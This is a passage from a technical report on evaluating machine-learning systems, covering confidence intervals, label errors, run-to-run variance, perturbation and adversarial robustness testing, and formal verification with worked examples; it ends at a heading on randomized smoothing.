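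The correction needs a reasonable number of sources. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) compared tests of 100 mathematics problems. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%, short of the intended 95%, because ten templates give little information about how much templates differ.

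Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation ρ from a separate pilot and widening the intervals to account for it, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. Earlier results can serve as the pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Qiu used ten earlier submissions to predict how much scores would vary for a typical new one. Tasks from one software project were much less alike than variants of one mathematics template, so 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Evaluators therefore have to measure the correlation, because the number of items per source does not determine how much information they add.

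### Comparing two systems on the same items

Evaluators often want to know which of two systems is better. If both systems process the same items, comparing them item by item gives a more precise answer than comparing their total scores. Suppose systems A and B classify the same 1,000 photographs with these results:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 920 | 10 |
| A wrong | 30 | 40 |

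A scores 93% and B scores 95%. If the evaluator treats these as two unrelated tests, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from −0.1 to 4.1 points, so A could still be the better system. But the systems gave equally good answers on 960 photographs, and only the other 40 can separate them. The paired standard error takes this into account:

standard error = √((share of items on which they differ − lead²) / n) = √((0.04 − 0.02²) / 1,000) = 0.63 points

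The interval for B's lead is now 0.8 to 3.2 points, which is good evidence that B is better on this kind of photograph.

Miller explains that pairing two models' results by item reduces uncertainty more when the models tend to get the same items wrong. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. The calculation needs results for each item, so readers cannot do it when developers publish only total scores.

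Before testing, evaluators can also use a power analysis to estimate how many items they need to detect a difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting B's two-point lead, they would need about 780 items if they tested both systems on the same items, or about 2,200 per system if they used separate test sets. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these comparisons, cites a 2020 finding that many standard language test sets are too small to detect the improvements that papers report.

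### The bootstrap

The formulas above work for averages of item scores. Average precision is different because each box's contribution depends on how the detector ranked all the other boxes. BLEU adds up n-gram counts across the whole test set before combining them. For such metrics, evaluators can estimate the uncertainty by resampling the test set, a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw items at random from the test set until the new sample is as large as the original. Return each item after drawing it, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
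2. Compute the metric on the new sample.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions.
4. Sort the results and remove the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

For the mole system's F1 of 0.53, this gives an interval from about 0.43 to 0.62. The evaluator should draw whole images instead of single boxes when testing an object detector, and whole patients instead of single scans when patients have several scans. To compare two systems, the evaluator computes both scores on each new sample and records the difference, which keeps the advantage of pairing.

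The bootstrap can't add information that the test set lacks. If a system answered every item correctly, it will also score 100% on every bootstrap sample, so the interval again has no width. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that both bootstrap intervals and the usual ones were too narrow on small test sets. They suggest Bayesian methods for small tests with metrics such as F1.

### Errors in the ground truth

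A larger test set reduces sampling error but doesn't correct wrong labels in the ground truth. Wrong labels distort the score most when the class of interest is rare. If annotators had labelled ten of the 950 healthy moles as melanoma, an error rate of about 1%, the ground truth would contain 60 melanomas. A perfect system would find only the 50 real ones, so its measured recall would be 83%.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten widely used datasets. They trained a model on each dataset and used its predictions to find items whose labels looked suspicious. Five crowd workers then reviewed each of these items, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. About half of the suspicious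 labels were wrong.

| Dataset | Content | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| 20news | Newsgroup messages | 1.09% |
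| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%, and the true figure is probably higher because workers reviewed only the items the method had flagged as suspicious. When experts also checked a random sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs, they judged 16% of the labels to be wrong, which raised the estimate for ImageNet to about 20%. In more than half of these additional cases, the given label was incomplete: both it and an alternative were right, for example because the photograph showed two objects. A system that names the other object loses marks if the test accepts only one answer.

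Label errors can affect rankings as well as scores, although the evidence is mixed. Removing the errors hardly changed the overall order of 34 ImageNet models. But Northcutt and colleagues also ranked the models on only the 1,428 photographs for which the workers agreed on a new label. NASNet, a large model, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce the annotators' typical mistakes. If such photographs made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would outscore the larger ResNet-50. However, the corrected labels came from a ResNet-50's predictions, so the choice of photographs may have favoured models of the same family.

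The researchers published corrected versions of the test sets, but newer benchmarks have errors too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes wrong answer keys in τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When scored only on tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents appeared better at predicting their own failures.

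### Variation between runs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so they may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Evaluators can measure prediction noise directly by running the test again. They can also reduce it by averaging several answers to each question:

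variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within questions / K) / n

In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce the variance of the score by a third, four by half and six by 56%. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are collected, because the differences between questions remain. Answers to the same question form a cluster, so it is a mistake to treat five answers to each of 200 questions as 1,000 independent items.

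Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, unless users will run the model that way. Temperature controls how freely the model chooses among possible words. At zero, a model with a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly would always get it right, and one with a 40% chance would always get it wrong. This makes scores vary more from question to question and can also shift the average. Outputs can still vary for other reasons, such as how a provider groups requests for processing, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies.

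Repeated runs also show whether an agent with a 70% average success rate fails on the same tasks every time or on different tasks in each run. Princeton University researchers, who ran each task five times with 14 models, point out that developers can target only the first kind of failure. NIST found a similar contrast between two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On questions about logical validity, their results varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question.

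NIST separated these effects with generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability together. In results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, the method often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check.

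Using an AI judge adds variation, because a different judge model or different wording of its instructions might shift all the scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, so the correct intervals would have been two to three times as wide. Adding more items to the test made the problem worse, because the interval became narrower without moving closer to the true value.

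### Differences in software

Confidence intervals also leave out differences between the programs that compute the scores. As earlier sections described, a change of tokeniser can move a BLEU score by more than a point, and two tools can give results that differ by over 100 mm for the same pair of outlines. Rerunning one of these programs would not reveal the problem, because it would give the same result each time.

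A commercial language model's score can also depend on the software that runs it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities from one provider to another, for example because one stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. It advises evaluators to record the provider and settings, compare a small trial run with published scores, and investigate any large discrepancy.

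### What evaluators report and what guidance recommends

Published evaluations often leave out uncertainty. Miller found error bars "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer tests in 2024. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was an exception, but Miller thought its intervals were probably too narrow for reading tests, where it didn't account for questions sharing a passage, and too wide for some other metrics. Bowyer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that evaluators rarely quantify statistical uncertainty, and *evalci* still described missing error bars as the norm in 2026. These are general judgements by people who want the practice to change, so they don't show how common the omission is.

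NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft identifies the random choice of answers and the choice of test items as two sources of variation that add together. It also warns that prompt format can cause variation that the statistical analysis misses. The draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers want NIST to make them a basic requirement of a test protocol.

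The international network's guidance, from July 2026, recommends reporting standard errors or intervals, running several trials per item and using power analysis to choose the number of items. As a rule of thumb, it also suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and keeping the rest for the final test, though the network notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more. Testing on separate items prevents tuning from inflating the score, but having fewer of them makes the result less precise. For a score of 80%, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 83% with 500 items, and from 71% to 87% if the evaluator keeps only 100 of them for the final test.

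The draft European standard for vision has a clause on resource requirements, which covers topics such as the size and diversity of the test data. CEN-CENELEC also recommends in the draft that test data be statistically representative of real operating conditions, with consistent and validated labels. None of the draft's headings mentions confidence intervals. The draft does require metric computations to be reproducible, but this doesn't show how uncertain a score is, because a calculation on too few items can still be reproduced. Unless the final text or the framework's accuracy part requires intervals, a provider could declare 80% recall based on 50 melanomas without telling buyers that the true figure may be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

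## How is robustness tested by changing the input?

An evaluator can test robustness by altering ordinary inputs, for example by blurring photographs or misspelling words, and measuring how much worse the system scores than on the originals. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (ISO, 2021) describes the usual sequence for neural networks. The evaluator states a robustness goal and its metrics, plans the tests in a written protocol, runs them, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system met the goal. If it did not, the evaluator returns to whichever step was at fault.

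The goal has to be specific. ISO rejects the goal of being robust to inputs unlike the training data, because a network could meet it fully or not at all depending on the inputs. For the mole system in the first section, a usable goal might be that recall falls by no more than 5 points when a shaky hand blurs the photograph. ISO's own improved example restricts the inputs to the same domain and refers to a list of metrics, but it doesn't name a perturbation or say how much performance may fall. Tamponi and colleagues call the ISO report highly generic and doubt that another document in the series could give providers enough detail.

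ISO (2025) circulated a draft standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, for comment. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS. Developers who follow the draft must document the perturbations they expect, then set and justify limits before testing. They must test perturbations separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations, since rain and darkness, for example, can affect a camera at the same time. The draft contains no numerical limits because these depend on the task and its context. It recommends repeating the tests when developers move a network to hardware with different numerical precision, which can change the network's robustness.

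### Two ways to score the effect

The first section described measuring the drop in a metric. In the draft's second method, the evaluator decides in advance how the system should respond to each altered input, then reports the share of inputs on which it does not respond that way.

Measuring the drop in accuracy and counting changed answers can give different results. Suppose the mole system classifies 1,000 photographs with 93% accuracy. After slight blurring, 40 correct answers become wrong and 40 wrong answers become correct. Accuracy is still 93%, but 80 answers have changed. A patient who sent two photographs of the same mole might get two different diagnoses.

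ISO distinguishes stability, where the output should stay the same when the input changes, from sensitivity, where the output may vary within a limit. In dimmer light, for example, a number-plate reader should return the same characters, while a system that estimates age might reasonably be allowed to vary by a year.

The method also affects what data the evaluator needs. Checking whether an answer changes doesn't require labelled inputs. Measuring a drop in accuracy usually does, but the normal and difficult inputs can come from separate collections. For example, an evaluator could compare street photos taken in sunshine with others taken in fog. But if the foggy photos also contain more lorries, the drop will partly reflect the lorries. Pairs of inputs that differ only in the tested condition avoid this problem.

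### Corrupted images

A standard set of perturbations for image classifiers has existed since 2019. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. Each kind had five levels of severity, giving 75 altered versions of the test set, together called ImageNet-C.

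Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each system's errors by those of a baseline, the older network AlexNet:

corruption error = sum of the system's error rates over five severities / sum of the baseline's error rates

Here is a made-up result for one corruption.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
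|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's error rate | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 45% | 120 |
| Baseline's error rate | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% | 280 |

The corruption error is 120/280, or about 43%. A second system with a 24% error rate at every severity would get the same result, though it would do worse than the first system in light fog and much better in thick fog. A report of each system's worst error rate would show 45% for the first and 24% for the second.

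The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 corruption errors, so it doesn't show how much they vary. The network ResNet-50 had a mean of 76.7%, but its errors ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruptions as an average weighted by how often each one occurs in the real world. Their benchmark weights all 15 equally, which is unlikely to match how often any particular camera encounters each one.

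A system can also have a low corruption error because it was more accurate to begin with. The relative corruption error corrects for this by first subtracting each network's error rate on unaltered images. If those rates were 8% for the system in the table and 25% for the baseline, the result would be (120 − 40) / (280 − 125), or 52%. ResNet-50 had a mean relative corruption error of 105%. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raised its error rate slightly more.

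Later classifiers have improved, but their ranking can still change when the images are corrupted. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), the network ConvNeXt scored 85.5% on unaltered photographs, ahead of DeiT at 84.6%. With one kind of camera noise, DeiT scored higher, at 75.4% to ConvNeXt's 72.3%.

Developers can also make the benchmark less informative by training on its corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and provide four extra corruptions for tuning. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the benchmark also leaves out rotated, shifted and partly covered images.

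### The average and the worst case in newer models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models that answer questions about pictures. It used 49 kinds of change, most at three severities, for 133 settings in total. On MMBench, a benchmark of mostly visual questions, the model Molmo2-8B lost about 2 points on average across these settings, but 34 in the worst one. The average would be badly misleading for a user whose software resizes images in the way that caused the 34-point loss.

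How severe a change looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much it lowered the models' scores. Strong darkening lowered the MMBench scores of nine of the models by an average of 1.6 points, while mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. An evaluator who tested only the changes that look most severe could miss the harmful ones.

Saxena and colleagues also ran the models without the image, because some questions can be answered from the text alone. They divided each drop in score by the number of points the image added. The table shows this ratio for the largest drop for two models. MMMU-Pro is a harder benchmark with more emphasis on reasoning.

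| Model and benchmark | Unaltered image | No image | Largest drop | Share of the image's benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B, MMBench | 88.4% | 40.0% | 33.9 points | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, MMBench | 88.4% | 40.2% | 26.3 points | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, MMMU-Pro | 31.5% | 24.4% | 7.4 points | 104% |

On MMMU-Pro, the image added just 7.1 points to Qwen3-VL-4B's score, and the worst perturbation removed all of them. Judged only by the drop in points, the model still looks most robust there.

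Worst-case figures also tend to overstate the drop in score, because the largest of many uncertain drops is likely to be too large by chance. The MMMU-Pro sample had 532 questions, so a score of 31.5% has a standard error of about 2 points, and the worst case was the largest of 133 drops. Evaluators can check for this by repeating the worst setting on new questions.

### CheckList: three kinds of language test

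Software engineers often test a program by giving it inputs for which they know how it should behave. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this approach to language systems with a method called CheckList. The tester lists abilities the system needs, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

- A **minimum functionality test** uses simple new examples with known answers.
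- An **invariance test** makes a change that should not affect the answer.
- A **directional expectation test** makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied these tests to commercial services that label text as positive, negative or neutral. The table shows how often three services failed one test of each kind.

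| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor" should not be negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Invariance | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change the label | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Directional expectation | Adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

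These services have changed since 2020, but the results show why ordinary test sets can miss such faults. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, scored similarly on film-review sentences containing negation, correctly labelling 91.5% and 93.9% of them. But on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%.

A system needs all three kinds of test. A program that labelled every text "neutral" would pass the invariance and directional tests in the table and fail only the minimum functionality tests.

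The method also seems to help testers. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language technology two hours to find faults in a model that identifies duplicate questions. People working without guidance found an average of 2.2 serious faults, those given a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those also given sentence templates found 6.2. These averages are rough because each group had only six people.

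A template can turn one sentence pattern into hundreds of test cases, so a single fault may cause a failure rate of 100%. The rate also doesn't measure how often users write such sentences. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 uses CheckList as an example of testing by failure rate and requires a limit on that rate, but developers would need to know how common the pattern is to set a sensible limit.

### Rewording the prompt

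To test a large language model, evaluators write a prompt containing instructions and the question. Another evaluator could word the same instructions differently or list the answer options in another order.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) measured the effect of changing the input on small open models from 2024 that decide whether to flag a text for moderation. The models answered with a letter. In one variation, the researchers swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", and in another they reworded the policy. Each cell gives the false alarm rate, then the miss rate.

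| Model and benchmark | Original | Letters swapped | Policy reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 21% / 0% | 16% / 3% | 24% / 0% |

Gemma-2-9B initially flagged too much, but swapping two letters made it miss nearly half of what it should have flagged. Rewording the policy hardly affected it. Qwen2.5-7B was fairly stable under both changes. A result for one model or one kind of change is therefore weak evidence about another.

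Larger and newer models can also be sensitive to changes in the prompt. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent an alien creature and scores how far it departs from familiar life. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five other prompts. Each average came from only ten responses, so some of the variation may be chance. In *AuAu* (2026), which tests recent models for authoritarian attitudes, reversing the order of the answer options changed the average score by only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. This suggests that option order has little effect on the average, although increases for some models could have cancelled out decreases for others.

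Some earlier studies found much larger effects. *The Wording Effect* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which formatting alone changed scores by tens of points. A review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the older model Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst. Training models to follow instructions raised their average scores, but much of this sensitivity remained.

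Findings differ on whether rewording also changes how models rank. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered scores significantly but left rankings fairly stable. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) cites a large study in which paraphrasing the instructions reversed some rankings. The results are compatible because the studies changed different parts of the prompt, and a small shift in scores can change the order of models that score nearly the same.

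*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) suggests that some apparent sensitivity to prompt changes may come from the scoring. If a scoring program accepts only "B" and a new prompt leads the model to write "The answer is B", the score falls even though the model chose the same option. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong would reveal this.

Reporting the average and range of scores over several prompts is more informative than reporting one score, but the share of questions a model answers correctly under every prompt is a stricter measure than even the lowest score. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under each of three wordings, so its average and lowest scores are both 80%. If the 20 errors fall on different questions each time, the model answers only 40 questions correctly under all three wordings. A company that lets customers phrase their own questions might care most about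 this stricter measure. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the worst wordings are often unpredictable, so evaluators cannot simply pick them out beforehand.

### Searching for the worst case

The tests described so far change the input without regard to the system's weaknesses. In adversarial testing, a program searches for a change that makes the system being tested fail. Unlike the AI Act, the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 counts resistance to such changes as robustness.

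The search can change an image only up to a fixed limit, so that the altered image still looks almost the same to a person. A common limit lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Other limits restrict the combined change over the whole image. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the system classifies correctly and for which the search finds no change within the limit that causes an error.

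Any failure the search finds is real, but a weak search can miss others, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true figure. Only a proof that covers every allowed change can give a lower limit. The next section describes such proofs.

Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 photographs correctly. One search for changes that cause errors makes it fail on 240 of those 940, which gives a robust accuracy of 70%. A second search makes it fail on 300, including 200 that the first search also found. Together the searches find failures on 340, so robust accuracy is at most 60%, lower than either search would show alone.

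For years, researchers tested their own defences with searches that were too weak. A defence could stop one search from finding errors without removing them. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed in 2019 that new defences often soon failed against new searches. A checklist from that year, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), advised evaluators to use several different searches, confirm that each had run long enough, and adapt the test to the defence.

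AutoAttack turned part of this advice into a standard suite of four searches with fixed settings. *RobustBench* used it to build a public leaderboard and reports that the suite almost always found lower robustness than the original papers had reported. Developers might still design defences that do well only against this suite, so the organisers welcome tests adapted to a particular defence. The RobustBench website is meant to show the lowest reliable figure from any test for each model's robust accuracy.

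A classifier's robustness score still depends on the search used. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers with one strong search and with AutoAttack on the same 1,000 photographs. The single search gave 11 of the classifiers scores 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. One network scored higher than another under the single search (48.4% to 46.0%) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%).

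Shortening the standard suite has a smaller effect. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one search, reduced the steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. Its scores were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. That difference is tolerable for a rough comparison, but it could decide which of two close competitors ranks higher.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents a way to test searches for input changes that make a model fail. It runs many searches on the same models, records the best result any of them achieves at each size of change, and measures how far each search falls short of that result. All the searches could still miss the same failures, because the comparison is only with the best known result.

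By contrast, the adversarial clause of the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 is only two sentences long. It defines the measure as the error rate under a fixed maximum change to the input, and gives individual search methods as examples but names no standard suite. Two providers could follow it with searches of very different strength and report error rates that look comparable.

### Where adversarial results stand

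*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 models that RobustBench listed as trained to resist adversarial changes. The last column compares each model's score on unaltered images with the score of a similar, normally trained network.

| Test images | Budget | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Difference from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per colour value | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
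| CIFAR-10 | Combined change of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps per colour value | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 steps per colour value | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

These are averages, and the best models do much better. The leader on CIFAR-10 with the 8-step budget scores 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.3% under AutoAttack. It still gets almost a quarter of these small, simple photographs wrong, either unaltered or after a change that people would barely notice.

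The last column is less certain than the others because Bunzel could not always find an ordinary network with the same design. When only exact matches are counted, the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points instead of 17.5. Even so, a buyer who sees only robust accuracy could overlook a considerable loss on ordinary images, which make up most of the system's work.

A good result also applies only to the budget tested. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leading CIFAR-10 models with several kinds of budget and reported an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. Resistance to random noise also does not imply resistance to a deliberate search. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence that had failed against adversarial changes still made a classifier's answers considerably steadier under ordinary changes.

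### Does the right answer stay the same?

All these scores depend on the evaluator knowing the right answer after the change. Swapping two neighbouring letters is a common way to imitate typing errors, but it can turn "unclear" into "nuclear". If the system then gives a different answer, that answer may be correct for the new sentence.

Editing an image can also change the right answer to a question about it. Saxena and colleagues flipped pictures or inverted their colours but kept the questions and answers the same. Colour inversion lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench and 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. The researchers conclude that perception tasks depend on absolute colours, which is plausible. But if a question asks for the colour of a car, inversion can change the right answer, so part of the drop may not be a fault in the models. Flipping a picture can likewise change the answer to a question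 about left and right, or top and bottom.

Rewording a prompt can also change its meaning more subtly. One of the *AlienBench* rewordings says that the creature "evolved" on its planet, which not all the other wordings specify. A model that invents a different kind of creature may simply be following the instructions.

Severe changes to an input may leave no recoverable answer. If fog completely hides a pedestrian, no system can find that person from the image, and the best response may be to hand control to someone else. Evaluators can ask people to label a sample of the altered inputs without seeing the originals, then correct the ground truth or remove items that people cannot answer. Such problems are less likely in adversarial image tests that allow only small changes to pixels. Text has no equally simple limit, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

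### Do artificial changes predict natural ones?

Adding fog to photographs with software is much easier than taking photographs in real fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, examined whether the two methods give similar results. They tested models trained to label every pixel of a street scene, first on images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at medium severity, then on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

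| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models. The overall correlation partly supports this, but the individual results are uneven. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so an evaluator cannot assume that a corruption represents the condition it is named after.

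The correlations also compare the models' scores, not how far each model falls below its normal performance. A model that is better in general will tend to score higher on both sets of images, which could account for some of the agreement. Even a perfect correlation would only show that the test ranks the models correctly. To find out how many pedestrians a particular model will miss in fog, its developers would have to test it on photographs taken in real fog.

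## Can robustness be proved instead of sampled?

An adversarial search can miss failures, and nobody can try every possible change. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by up to 8 steps in either direction gives as many as 17^3072 altered versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Formal verification covers them all at once by calculating with ranges of values instead of single images.

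The usual property to prove is local robustness:

for every input x′ within distance ε of x, the predicted class of x′ is the same as that of x

Here x is one test input and ε (epsilon) is the size limit for the change. As in adversarial search, the limit can apply to the change in each value or to the combined change. The property requires only that the predicted class stay the same, so it can hold even when that class is wrong.

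### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is the published standard for proving robustness. It explains how to choose and apply formal methods but does not require developers to use them. The developer expresses the network and the requirement mathematically, then runs a tool that proves the requirement holds, finds a counterexample, or reaches no conclusion.

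Developers who follow the standard have several duties:

- They must describe the domain, the set of possible inputs, by clearly defined attributes. For a face detector, one attribute could be a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels.
- To prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs, they must state a stability property.
- They must specify at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the stability they expect.
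- If they compare networks, the networks must perform the same task, and the criterion must have the same domain and objective for each.

Developers can check whether the output is stable up to a fixed limit, or look for the largest set of inputs on which it is stable. In ISO/IEC's example of a local property, a photograph of a car keeps its label under any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A proof of this property covers only that photograph. A global property covers every possible input, but it is harder to state for images because individual pixels have no meaning.

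CEN and CENELEC plan to adopt the text unchanged as a European standard. The latest stage listed in the catalogue entry for CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* is dated January 2023.

### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bound propagation works through a network layer by layer, calculating the lowest and highest value that each part can take. Suppose a network has two inputs and two classes. Its margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of the other class, is:

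margin = 2 × ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2)

ReLU, a common component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The predicted class stays the same as long as the margin is positive. For the input (1.0, 0.2), the margin is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. If each input can move by up to 0.1, the calculation is:

1. x1 is between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2 is between 0.1 and 0.3.
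2. 2 × ReLU(x1) is between 1.8 and 2.2.
3. ReLU(x1 + x2) is between 1.0 and 1.4.
4. The margin is at least 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4.

This proves the property, because the margin can't reach zero. With ε at 0.3, the same steps give a lower bound of 1.4 − 1.8 = −0.4, which doesn't prove the property. The property is still true, since the smallest margin any allowed input produces is 0.2, at (0.7, 0.5). The bound is too low because the method used 0.7 for x1 in one term and 1.3 in the other, and no single input has both values.

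| ε | Interval lower bound | True minimum | Is the property true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | Proof |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 | Yes | No conclusion |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −0.2 | No | No conclusion |

A verification method is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property is true. Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete. In this example, it can prove robustness only for ε below 0.2, although the network is robust for any ε below 0.4.

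### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides a problem that the bounds cannot settle into smaller ones. With ε at 0.3, x1 runs from 0.7 to 1.3. For the upper half of that range, the interval bound is 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2, so that half needs no more work. For the lower half, the bound is 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, so the tool splits that half at x1 = 0.85. The bounds for the resulting two quarters are 0.05 and 0.2. All the pieces now have positive bounds, which proves the property for the whole range.

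If the property is false, the tool can find a counterexample by testing points inside the remaining pieces. When ε is 0.5, for example, the input (0.5, 0.7) is a counterexample because its margin is −0.2.

Splitting the inputs works well when there are only a few inputs. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, splitting every colour value once would create 2^3072 pieces. Many tools therefore split on the ReLUs instead. In one branch, a ReLU's input is negative and its output is zero, and in the other, the input passes through unchanged. Once the tool has fixed every ReLU, the network is linear on that branch, and standard methods can find its exact minimum. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks, but each undecided ReLU can double the number of branches, so the tool may run out of time.

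Tighter bounds reduce the splitting needed. Linear bound propagation describes each part of the network with formulas that depend on the inputs, instead of two numbers. In the example with ε at 0.3, both ReLUs always receive positive numbers, so the margin simplifies to x1 − x2. The tool finds the exact minimum, 0.2, without splitting.

### Randomized smoothing

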